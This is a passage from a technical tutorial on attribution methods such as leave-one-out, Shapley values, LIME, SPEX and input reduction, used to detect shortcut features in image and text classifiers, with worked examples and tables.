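Suppose a pneumonia classifier responds to two cues on a radiograph, a hospital tag (A) and the typeface of the printed date (B). The output is 0.9 with both cues and 0.1 with neither. The cues are redundant if either one is enough to identify the hospital, and they form a conjunction if the classifier needs both. They might also each add 0.4 separately.

| | Output with A only or B only | Leave-one-out score of each cue | Drop when both are removed | Shapley value of each cue |
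|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Both cues are needed | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Each cue adds 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

When either of two cues is enough to identify the hospital, removing one leaves the other, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, the same as a feature the classifier ignores. This is a serious weakness in a search for shortcuts, since a hospital can leave several traces on its scans and a bulk sender can reuse a whole block of text.

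The Shapley value is nonzero for both cues. If either cue is enough, the first one restored gets 0.8 and the other gets nothing. If both are needed, the second one restored gets the 0.8. Each cue comes first in half the orders, so each averages 0.4 in both cases. An investigator who sees only these values cannot tell whether covering the tag would change the prediction.

Removing the pair as well as each cue alone settles the question. With redundant cues, removing both lowers the output by 0.8 although the separate drops add up to 0. With a conjunction, removing both again lowers it by 0.8, but the separate drops add up to 1.6. If the cues act separately, the two figures match. The interaction formula that Thies and colleagues use reduces, for two features, to

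f(A and B) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither)

which is −0.8 for the redundant cues, +0.8 for the conjunction and 0 for the cues that act separately.

LIME's scores depend on the weights. If all four copies of the radiograph count equally, each cue gets 0.4 in every row of the table, as with the Shapley value. If instead the full radiograph has a weight of 1, each copy with one cue missing has 0.5, and the copy with neither cue has 0.1, the redundant cues get 0.16 each and the cues in the conjunction get 0.64 each. As LIME gives relatively more weight to copies close to the original, its scores get closer to those of leave-one-out and it misses redundant cues more easily.

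Removing cues in pairs is not always enough. If the hospital's name also appears in the margin, and any one of the three cues identifies the hospital, removing two of them still doesn't change the output. An investigator who suspects this can remove all traces of the hospital together. Li and colleagues automate a similar search by training a second model to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the classifier's decision.

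Li and colleagues also found redundancy in word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. One of the 50 numbers in a popular set of vectors dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, a different number became dominant. Both numbers were correlated with how common a word is, and performance did not drop after they removed both and retrained. Unlike in the radiograph example, the networks were retrained between removals, but the result shows that a model can readily replace one cue with another that carries similar information.

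### How many runs each method needs

Each masked copy requires another run of the classifier. The table gives the number of runs for inputs of 20 and 200 words.

| Method | Number of runs | 20 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 21 | 201 |
| Leave-one-out and all pairs | n + 1 + n(n − 1)/2 | 211 | 20,101 |
| LIME | chosen by the investigator | e.g. 5,000 | e.g. 5,000 |
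| Shapley values from 1,000 random orders | 1,000(n − 1) + 2 | 19,002 | 199,002 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the classifier on every subset of the features. For 20 words, that means 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 runs, or about 15 hours at a twentieth of a second each. Every extra word doubles the number of runs. Testing all pairs is quick for a short email but slow for a long one, and testing all groups of three or four soon becomes impractical.

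The number of altered copies LIME uses stays the same for longer inputs only because the investigator fixes it. For a 200-word input, LIME has to estimate ten times as many weights from the same 5,000 copies as for a 20-word input, so the scores are less certain.

### Finding interactions in long inputs

Recent methods avoid testing every group by assuming that only a few groups matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the prediction from positive to negative, because "never" and "fails" are favourable only in combination. Methods that score single words give each of them a positive score, which wrongly suggests that "fails" is favourable on its own.

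SPEX represents the classifier's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of features, and assumes that nearly all the terms are close to zero and that the large ones involve only a few features. It chooses its masks with an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. Each run of the classifier mixes the effects of many groups, and the decoding algorithm finds the few groups that would produce the observed outputs. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so at the same settings, going from 100 features to 1,000 increases the number of runs by only half. Even with 100 features, though, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five features.

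*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut this number about tenfold in tests on sentiment classification and image captioning, and its explanations predicted the model's output on masked inputs equally well. The saving comes from a pattern in the interactions between features. In 20 examples from these two tasks, when a group of features had a large effect, more than 80% of the groups formed by leaving out one member also had a large effect. ProxySPEX therefore masks the input at random, fits a series of small decision trees to the outputs, and reads the important groups off the trees. At the settings tested, a 256-word review would take between 4,096 and 16,384 runs, while removing every pair of words would take over 32,000. Fitting the trees also takes time, so the method was only about three times faster for a small language model and about five times faster for a larger model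 that handles images and text.

Both two-cue shortcuts fit this pattern. Averaged over all masks, each cue changes the output by 0.4 on its own, which gives the trees a starting point. The method has more trouble when single features show no average effect. Suppose a classifier gives 0.9 if exactly one of two words is present and 0.1 otherwise. Adding a word then raises the output by 0.8 half the time and lowers it by 0.8 the other half. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse when large groups of features matter but their smaller subsets don't.

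ProxySHAP, a method from Thies and colleagues, also fits trees to the outputs but computes interaction scores directly from the leaves, which is much faster. It can then estimate the trees' errors and correct for them. Across 54 datasets, it had a lower error than ProxySPEX for the same number of runs, often by several orders of magnitude. This comparison does not show how many fewer runs an investigator would need for the same accuracy. In many of the tabular tests, the model being explained was made of decision trees, which could favour a method based on trees, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on language models, image models and others not built from trees.

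### Sampling noise and disagreement

Methods that use random masks give slightly different scores each time they are run. In the radiograph with redundant cues, the tag gets either 0.8 or 0 in each random order, so the average of m orders has a standard error of 0.4/√m. With 100 orders the standard error is 0.04, so a score of 0.03 for another feature could be noise, and two features with true scores of 0.40 and 0.36 could easily swap places in a ranking. Halving the standard error takes 400 orders.

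Noise is a bigger problem for interactions than for single features. Thies and colleagues derive limits on the variance of an estimator that reuses each masked copy for every feature. For a fixed number of runs, going from 10 features to 100 doubles the limit for single features but multiplies it by ten for pairs. They advise using their correction mainly with fewer than 30 features, because in larger problems it can add more error than it removes. An investigator can repeat any of these calculations with a new random sample to see whether the suspected feature keeps its score. Leave-one-out does not have this sampling noise if the classifier and the replacement value are fixed.

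Different methods can disagree even with unlimited runs, as they did for the redundant cues, where the leave-one-out score was 0 and the Shapley value was 0.4. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, using a modified version of the trolley problem, a moral puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley. The modified version had no dilemma and one clearly correct answer, but GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, gave that answer only 8% of the time. SHAP ranked individual occurrences of "trolley" highest, while SPEX found a strong joint effect of two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever".

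Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect on the answers, while replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. A likely explanation is that the model recognised the famous puzzle from the combination of words and gave the usual answer. But changing four words also alters the text more than changing one, so a fair comparison would include replacing four other words.

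The SHAP scores may still have been calculated correctly. A Shapley value averages a word's effect over all combinations of the other words, including nearly empty texts, so a word can score high even if replacing it in the complete text doesn't change the answer. When methods disagree, making the edit in question is therefore more useful than averaging the scores or taking a vote.

### The impossibility theorems

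In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that some conclusions do not follow from attribution scores, however accurate the calculation. The theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for a baseline, such as a black image or the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input.

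An example with a single feature shows the problem. Suppose a classifier's output f depends only on the brightness of a hospital tag, from 0 for black to 1 for white. If the tag on a radiograph has a brightness of 0.5 and the baseline is black, completeness requires the tag's score to be f(0.5) − f(0), regardless of the output at other brightnesses.

One classifier might give 0.9 at every brightness from 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.1 at black. The tag's score is then 0.8, although making the tag slightly lighter or darker doesn't change the output. Another classifier might give 0.5 at black, 0.1 at a brightness of 0.4, 0.5 at 0.5 and 0.9 at 0.6. The tag's score is then 0, although changing its brightness by 0.1 in either direction changes the output by 0.4. A score of 0 therefore does not show that the output is insensitive to a feature, and a positive score does not show that increasing the feature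 would raise the output.

The main theorem makes this general. Suppose that an investigator wants to tell whether a model behaves in one way or another when a feature changes slightly, and decides from the scores alone. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability of detecting the behaviour in any model that has it, and the specificity the lowest probability of correctly ruling it out in any model that lacks it. For any decision rule,

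specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and guessing at random already achieves equality. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this directly to spurious features, with the example of whether a model is sensitive to the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray.

The proof requires that the feature can vary within a range around its current value, and that the baseline includes values outside the small neighbourhood the investigator is asking about. It also requires a set of possible models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour farther away. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. Linear models do not, and for them the scores give the right answer. An investigator with good reason to think a model is simple can therefore infer more from its scores.

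The theorem concerns the worst case among all possible models, so the scores might be more reliable on models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tables and three image collections. They changed single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores had predicted which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and a version of LIME that makes small random changes did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test was demanding because each feature was a single pixel, whereas an investigator who suspects a tag would normally change all its pixels together.

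The theorems do not cover leave-one-out, which is not complete, or words that can only be present or absent, but similar failures occur in both cases. If the output is high only when exactly one of two words is present, both words have a Shapley value of 0 in a text that contains both, even though deleting either one raises the output by 0.8. Leave-one-out with a black replacement would give a score of 0 for the second tag classifier, because that classifier's output with the black replacement equals its original output. A leave-one-out score measures only the effect of substituting that particular replacement for the feature.

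Direct queries can answer the question about small changes. The investigator tries n random values near the current one and declares the model sensitive if any of them changes the output by more than a threshold ε. This test never raises a false alarm about a model that ignores the feature. Its probability of detecting a model that does respond is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the largest change tried and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. If L is 1, five queries are enough to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in one feature, with a probability of 92%. For ten features that vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000 for a probability above 90%.

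An investigator needs that many queries only if they know nothing about which change might matter. A single edit that changes the output proves that the classifier is sensitive to that edit. Even if many edits leave the output unchanged, the classifier might still respond to an untried one, and the formula bounds that risk only if L is known.

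## Finding recurring features across many predictions

A high score for "regards" in one email is weak evidence about the spam filter as a whole, because it might come from sampling noise or an unusual combination of words. If the word scores high in hundreds of emails that otherwise have little in common, the investigator has a hypothesis about the model. A useful hypothesis names the feature, the class and the kind of input, so that someone else can try to refute it. An example is "in short emails from new senders, 'regards' raises the probability of spam".

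### Choosing which predictions to explain

Explaining every prediction is usually impractical, so the investigator has to sample. The best source is live traffic, the inputs the classifier receives in use, because a test set often contains the same spurious correlations as the training set. A random sample shows how common a feature is but can miss a rare one. If a shortcut affects 1% of inputs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance.

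It therefore helps to add inputs that are more likely to expose a shortcut, such as confident errors. A filter that gives an ordinary email a 0.98 probability of spam must be responding strongly to something in it. Live traffic rarely comes with correct labels, so the investigator may have to find these errors through complaints or by checking some predictions by hand. Errors alone are not enough, because a shortcut that works, like the tag on the horse pictures, mostly produces correct answers. The sample should also include a fixed number of inputs from each rare group, such as a hospital that supplies only one scan in 200.

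These additions distort the totals. Suppose confident errors make up 1% of the traffic but half of the sample, and "regards" scores high in half of those errors and nowhere else. The word then scores high in 25% of the sample but 0.5% of the traffic, so the investigator has to weight each group by its share of the traffic before estimating how common the problem is.

Searching thousands of words also turns up some that score high by luck. If 5,000 words have no real effect and a cut-off wrongly admits 1% of them, 50 will look suspicious. Searching one half of the sample and checking the findings on the other half is a simple precaution.

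### Adding up the scores

Ribeiro and colleagues arrange the LIME scores in a table W with one row per input and one column per feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute value of feature j's score in input i, or zero if the explanation does not use the feature. For text, they define the overall importance of a word as

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The square root leaves the ranking unchanged but narrows the gap between common and rare words.

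A sum of absolute values favours common words, even when their scores are only noise. If "the" appears in 1,000 emails with an average absolute score of 0.01, its total is 10. If "regards" appears in 20 emails with a score of 0.4 in each, its total is only 8. LIME's limit on the number of words per explanation removes much of this noise, but leave-one-out has no such limit. *NormLime* (2019) takes a weighted average over only the explanations that use the feature, and gives more weight to those in which the feature is relatively important. However, an average can favour rare words, and a word that appears in a single email can top the list.

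Absolute values also hide the direction of an effect. A word that raises the probability of spam in half the emails and lowers it in the other half gets the same total as one that always raises it, while in a signed total the first word's effects would cancel out. It is safer to report the number of inputs, the average score and the share of positive scores together. A full total also requires a computationally intensive calculation for every token of every document, as *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) points out. The paper's method, which builds lists of top terms for tasks such as spam detection, reduces the computation and uses a probabilistic model to discount irrelevant occurrences of a word.

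Explanations of image predictions are harder to add up because the same position can contain different things in different images. Totals by position work for radiographs if the patients are lined up in the same way and the tag is always in the same corner, but they work badly for ordinary photographs. When Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged the heat maps for pictures of ships, the brightest area was the centre of the image, although the network relied on different parts of different ships. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested grouping superpixels by a property such as colour, but did not try it.

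*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides each image into blocks and ranks the blocks by their importance to each of three models: the classifier under investigation, a second model that predicts a sensitive attribute such as the patient's sex, and a reference model with less bias. It averages each model's rankings over all images, then uses a permutation test to estimate whether the models' rankings agree more than chance would explain. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that the result is a map for the dataset as a whole. If one hospital puts its tag on the left and another on the right, the map cannot show which images have the tag on which side.

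### Submodular pick

A ranked list of words lacks context, so an investigator also needs to read some of the explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues' method for choosing them, submodular pick, looks for a small set of inputs whose explanations together use as many important features as possible. It measures this by the coverage

c(V) = Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V] · Iⱼ

where V is the set of chosen inputs. The bracket equals 1 if at least one explanation in V uses feature j, and 0 otherwise.

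Suppose there are four emails and every word in an explanation has a score of 1. "Prize" appears in three explanations, so its importance is √3, or about 1.73. "Claim" and "regards" each appear in two and have an importance of √2, or about 1.41. "Meeting" appears in one and has an importance of 1.

| Email | Words in its explanation | Coverage if chosen first | Added coverage after email 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
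| 1 | prize, claim | 3.15 | 0 |
| 2 | prize, claim, regards | 4.56 | – |
| 3 | prize, regards | 3.15 | 0 |
| 4 | meeting | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The method picks email 2 first because it has the highest coverage. Emails 1 and 3 then add nothing new, so it picks email 4 second. "Submodular" refers to this pattern of diminishing returns. Finding the best possible set takes too long when there are many inputs, but choosing the input that adds the most coverage at each step always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

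Submodular pick avoids showing near-identical explanations, but someone looking for shortcuts may need to see them. Once email 2 has covered "regards", showing the word again adds no coverage, so the reader sees it in only one message. After spotting a suspicious word, the investigator should read every explanation that uses it.

### The 20 Newsgroups study

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this approach on 20 Newsgroups, a widely used collection of posts from internet discussion groups. They trained a support vector machine classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism by their words, and it was right on 94.0% of the test posts. But when they explained one of its predictions with LIME, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

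The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. If the two classes were the same size, predicting "atheism" whenever the word appeared and "Christianity" otherwise would be right about 72% of the time. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of frequent posters.

Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class from public directories to test how well the classifier would do on other data. They also trained a second classifier after removing many of the words they did not expect to generalise.

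| Classifier | Accuracy on test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would give 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little that applied to them. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. The cleaned one still did nearly 20 points worse on the web pages than on the posts. Some of that gap may come from remaining shortcuts, and some from differences between how people write web pages and posts.

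Ribeiro and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to choose between the two classifiers. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six documents with up to six highlighted words per classifier. Most chose the better classifier, and they did so more often when submodular pick had selected the documents than when they were picked at random.

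In a second experiment, workers tried to improve the original classifier. Ten people each looked at ten explanations, each containing ten words, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. The researchers then trained a new classifier for each person without the words that person had marked. Five more workers repeated the task on each of these ten classifiers, which produced 50 classifiers, and another such round produced 250. Average accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds, although the workers never saw those pages. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes.

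The workers removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random selection, and the classifiers produced with submodular pick did better on the web pages. At least half of the workers chose 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose 68. This agreement was possible because anyone can see that "Host" has no bearing on atheism. The same procedure would be less reliable for radiographs, where a layperson cannot tell a meaningful shadow from an irrelevant one. People can also miss an unexpected shortcut in explanations like these.

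### Clustering the explanations

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the photographer's tag on the horse pictures with a propagation method rather than by perturbation. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the classifier's output and passes it backwards through the model, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each part contributed. Every pixel ends up with a share, and the shares add up to the output. The heat maps for the older classifier were brightest in the lower left corner, where the tag was, while those for the deep network highlighted the horse and rider. No one had noticed the tags in the collection of 9,963 pictures until researchers looked at such heat maps. The researchers then checked the finding by cutting out the tag and pasting it onto the Ferrari.

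Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, so Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) sorts them into groups. It shrinks all the heat maps to the same small size and applies spectral clustering, which links each map to the ones most like it and looks for groups with many links inside and few to the outside. A large jump between consecutive eigenvalues, a series of numbers produced by the calculation, suggests how many distinct groups there are. A person then looks at examples from each group.

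SpRAy found four groups in the older classifier's horse pictures. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two it used the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The tag formed two groups because SpRAy compares heat maps by position. If each photographer had put the tag somewhere different, it might not have formed a group.

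SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the deep network, which had passed the test with the tag. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the pictures at the edges. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

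An investigator can apply the same clustering to perturbation scores. This is slower than using LRP, which needs only one forward and one backward pass per image. The sliding square with 625 positions would require about 6.2 million runs for the 9,963 pictures. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* also points out that clustering has no built-in test of whether a group could have arisen by chance.

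*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) looks for unusual predictions rather than groups. It measures how much each prediction depends on an image and how much on the accompanying text, then compares this balance with the 25 most similar cases in a reference set. When the researchers planted a hospital tag in chest X-rays, 77.7% of predictions depended mainly on the image, whereas without the tag 71.7% had depended mainly on the text. The method flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms, but the test groups had only 10 to 15 inputs each. Each shortcut was also rare in the reference set. If half of the reference images had carried the tag, a prediction on a tagged image would have looked normal.

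### An automated search through ImageNet

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, automate the search by using boxes that people have drawn around the labelled object in each photograph. They drop the 196 patches of an image one at a time and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. Their main index is

M-TSI = largest drop for a patch outside the box / largest drop for a patch inside the box

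A value above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the object. A second index, A-TSI, uses the average drops instead. Dropping the patches avoids the bias that comes from painting them black, but the search takes a lot of computation, with 197 runs for every image.

Kang and colleagues applied the method to three vision transformers with the same architecture but different training, using about 39,000 ImageNet photographs. They left out 11,221 others whose box covered almost the whole picture. On correctly classified photographs, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the highest average M-TSI for all three networks. In some photographs with high values, the most influential patches lay on a watermark. After looking at several hundred images, the researchers concluded that networks often recognised sports equipment from the people around it, and that some of the boxes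 were wrong or incomplete.

These three classes also have very small objects, which alone can raise the index. If an object covers only one patch and all the drops are random noise, the most influential patch will lie outside the box 195 times out of 196. The keyboard around a space bar is also a sensible cue, since a person would use it too. A high value is therefore a reason to inspect a class, and Kang and colleagues describe the index as a proxy for reliance on spurious features.

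For the network trained with labels, the average M-TSI was 0.64 on photographs that all three networks classified correctly and 0.94 on the rest. This difference comes from small objects, since the correctly classified photographs had the higher average when the box covered more than 80 patches. Among the errors, the index was highest when the network was unsure, at 1.13 for confidence below 25% and 0.87 for confidence above 75%. An investigator who samples only confident errors would therefore miss many errors with a high index.

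The method can also miss a cue that fills many patches, such as the water behind a waterbird, because it drops only one patch at a time. Boxes don't help with text either. A more promising way to find candidate features in text is to have a language model propose patterns to test, as in *UNMASK* (2026).

### Removing everything the classifier does not need

The opposite approach is to keep removing parts of the input as long as the prediction stays the same, and see what is left. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) call this input reduction in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. At each step they delete the word whose absence least lowers the probability of the original prediction, and stop before the prediction changes. They also explore several sequences of deletions in parallel to find shorter reduced inputs.

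Input reduction can find cues that leave-one-out misses, such as the redundant tag and typeface on the radiograph. If reduction removes the tag first, it has to keep the typeface to preserve the prediction. But the result shows only one set of features that is enough to preserve the prediction. In an email with "prize" and "regards", either word alone keeps the linear spam filter's probability above 0.5. Reduction removes "regards" first because it has the smaller weight, so the result contains only "prize" and doesn't show that the filter also uses "regards".

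Feng and colleagues tested three networks. One answered questions about a paragraph, one answered questions about a picture, and one judged whether a sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. On average, the inputs shrank to between 1.5 and 2.3 words. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the network still gave the right answer, while its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The network still had the full paragraph, so it may have been choosing a likely answer from it while making little use of the question. This does not as easily explain another example, in which the first sentence described a man and woman dancing in the street and the second shrank to "dancing". The network still classified the pair as a contradiction, with a confidence of 0.706.

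People could not do the same. Crowd workers' score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100 when they saw the reduced questions about paragraphs. They split almost evenly when asked to choose between a reduced input and one with the same number of words removed at random.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for similar remnants in images. They define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of pixels S for which

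f(x_S) ≥ τ

where x_S is the image with every pixel outside S replaced by the average colour, f is the probability of the predicted class and τ is a chosen threshold, such as 0.99. They find it by repeatedly masking the pixel that matters least. Testing every remaining pixel at each step is too slow for large photographs, so there they use the gradient to mask many pixels at once.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the networks needed on average less than 5% of the pixels to reach 99% confidence, and these pixels looked like scattered dots. Four people who tried to classify pictures from 5% of the pixels were right 19.2% of the time. On ImageNet, a network needed about 9% of the image to reach 90% confidence, and the pixels were concentrated along the borders. For a pizza, they lay along the edge of the plate and the table, and for a panda, they included bamboo.

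### Shortcut or overconfidence?

A remaining word such as "did" might reveal a shortcut, or the network might be overconfident on an input unlike its training data. Feng and colleagues favour the second explanation. One of their example questions was about where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised. With "Broncos" deleted, a reader could no longer tell which team the question was about, but the network's confidence stayed at about 0.9. The network had never been trained to give low confidence on incomplete questions.

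They then trained the networks further, rewarding them for being uncertain about the remnants and for answering correctly on complete inputs. Accuracy hardly changed, and the average remnant of a question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The networks evidently did not need to be confident about the remnants to do well on complete inputs.

Carter and colleagues argue that their pixel subsets contain real patterns in the data. To show this, they trained new networks only on the remaining 5% of pixels. The results for ResNet20, a small convolutional network, were:

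| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| complete | complete | 92.5% |
| complete | selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| complete | random 5% of pixels | 10.0% |
| selected 5% of pixels | selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| random 5% of pixels | random 5% of pixels | 50.3% |

The fourth row does not settle the matter, even though a network cannot learn from pure noise and then succeed on new images. The original network selected the pixels, on the test images too, to preserve its own prediction, so the choice of pixels could reveal that prediction. For example, if a selector kept pixels on the left for ships and on the right for horses, a new network could tell the two apart from the positions alone. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that features selected with knowledge of the true label can predict it better than the complete input does. Carter and colleagues used the predicted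 label, which does not directly reveal the true one but matches it 92.5% of the time. The last row avoids this problem because its pixels were chosen at random, and it shows that even random pixels contain a good deal of information, perhaps mostly about colour.

The other evidence is mixed. A second ResNet18 network, trained from different random weights, classified the first one's pixel subsets with only 25.8% accuracy. Carter and colleagues conclude that the data contain many different patterns that a network could learn, but the low accuracy could also reflect a quirk in how one network responds to masked images. However, misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them. Lower confidence should normally mean that more pixels are needed, so overconfidence alone does not explain the smaller subsets.

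The most useful remnants for an investigator are those that recur across inputs and that a person can name. If reduction leaves "regards" in 80 out of 100 spam emails, or the edge of a plate in most pictures of pizza, the investigator can test that feature in complete, ordinary inputs. Scattered pixels that differ from one copy of a network to the next don't identify a feature to test, whatever causes the network's confidence.

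### Working with a deployed system

Investigators outside the organisation that runs a classifier usually have much less access than these researchers had. Some services return only a label, without a probability. Leave-one-out then often gives every part of the input a score of zero, as it would for the message with both "prize" and "regards", which stays "spam" when either word is deleted alone.

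LIME still works, because f(z) can be 1 for "spam" and 0 for "not spam". Suppose the investigator makes copies of the message, randomly keeping each of the two words half the time. All of the copies with "regards" are labeled "spam", as are half of those without it, a difference of 0.5. The difference for "prize" is also 0.5, so the labels show that both words matter but not that one has the larger weight. With 200 copies in each group, the standard error of each difference is at most 0.05. *Label Forensics* (2025) covers a stricter case, in which the service returns only labels and every query must be a natural sentence. The investigator there uses an open language model to write varied sentences instead of masking words.

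Query limits restrict how many predictions an investigator can explain. At 5,000 copies per explanation, a limit of 10,000 queries a day allows two LIME explanations. *GLIME* (2023) describes a variant that gives stable scores with 200 to 400 copies, which would allow 25 to 50 explanations a day. If the service returns probabilities, leave-one-out is a reasonable way to screen many messages before examining a few of them more closely, since it needs about 200 queries for a 200-word email.

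A service may also change the input before the classifier receives it. If it strips email signatures, deleting "regards" from a signature has no effect on the score, even if the classifier would count the word elsewhere. If it passes on only the first 500 words, deleting one of them adds the 501st, and the change in score combines the effects of removing one word and adding another. The padding that became a sign of an aeroplane was also a preprocessing step. The scores therefore describe the whole service, and an investigator without access to its parts cannot tell which one caused a change in score.

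The classifier can also change during the investigation. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) examined Perspective API, an often retrained service that scores how toxic a comment is. Its scores had shifted enough that the same comparison of language models led to different conclusions at different times. An investigator can check for such changes by sending the same set of inputs at the start and end of every session. If the outputs differ, scores from before and after the change should not be added together. The owner of a system can also make explanations based on deleting and replacing input misleading, so an outside audit should not rely on them alone.

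## Testing a suspected feature by editing inputs

A high attribution score for "regards" suggests that the spam filter may rely on the word, but damaged grammar, missingness bias or sampling noise can also produce a high score. To test whether the filter relies on it, an investigator edits complete, ordinary emails, changing the suspected feature and as little else as possible.

### Removal, insertion and a control edit

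In a removal test, the investigator replaces "regards" with another closing, such as "best wishes". In an insertion test, they add "regards" to emails that lack it. If the filter gives any edited email a higher spam probability, both edits raise the probability. If it relies on the word as a sign of spam, removing the word lowers the probability and inserting it raises it.

The two tests also detect different shortcuts. For the pneumonia classifier with two redundant cues, removing the hospital tag changed nothing, but adding it to a scan with neither cue would raise the output by 0.8. If the classifier instead needed both cues, adding the tag to a scan with neither would change nothing, but removing it from a scan with both would reveal the shortcut.

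A control edit changes something of similar size that should not matter, such as "Hello" to "Good morning", and leaves the suspected feature in place. For email j, the effect of removing the feature is

dⱼ = p(email j without the feature) − p(email j with the control edit)

where p is the probability of spam. The investigator reports the mean of these differences with a 95% confidence interval,

d̄ ± t · s/√n

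where n is the number of emails, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and t is a constant that is 2.57 for six emails and close to 2 for large samples. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Email | Original | "Regards" reworded | Control edit | Difference dⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.90 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.86 | −0.31 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.70 | −0.29 |
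| 4 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.36 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.56 | −0.13 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 | −0.24 |

The mean difference is −0.24, with an interval from −0.36 to −0.12. Rewording "regards" lowered the scores of three of the six emails to below 0.5, while the control edit lowered none that far. Treating the two columns as unrelated groups would give an interval from −0.46 to −0.02, nearly twice as wide, because the emails' scores differ so much before any editing.

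The interval assumes that the emails are independent, which fails if one sender wrote all six. The investigator should draw a fresh sample of emails containing "regards", because reusing those in which the word scored highest would exaggerate its effect.

For images, making the same replacement elsewhere in the picture can serve as the control. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations and Correcting them with an Explanation-based Learning*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022) trained a network on small pictures of clothes in which each class had a square planted in its own fixed position. They divided sneaker pictures into 49 patches and replaced each patch in turn with the matching patch from 50 shirt pictures. The network's confidence fell sharply when the planted square was replaced and much less for the other 48 patches. The fall was smaller when the patch from the shirt was bright, perhaps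 because the network responded to it as it did to the square. The results cover only four sneaker pictures, but the smaller falls at the other patches make it unlikely that the replacement itself caused the sharp fall.

### Deleting a word or rewording it

Deleting "terrible" from "The plot was terrible" also deletes the evidence that the review is negative. A good sentiment classifier should then assign a lower probability to the negative label, so a drop does not reveal a fault. Rewording the sentence as "I kept hoping the plot would end" removes the word but keeps the negative opinion. If the probability still falls a long way, the classifier depends on the word itself and not only on what the reviewer meant.

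This distinction matters a great deal for words that carry some of the meaning the label depends on, such as "not" or an insult, and less for "regards", which has almost no bearing on whether an email is spam.

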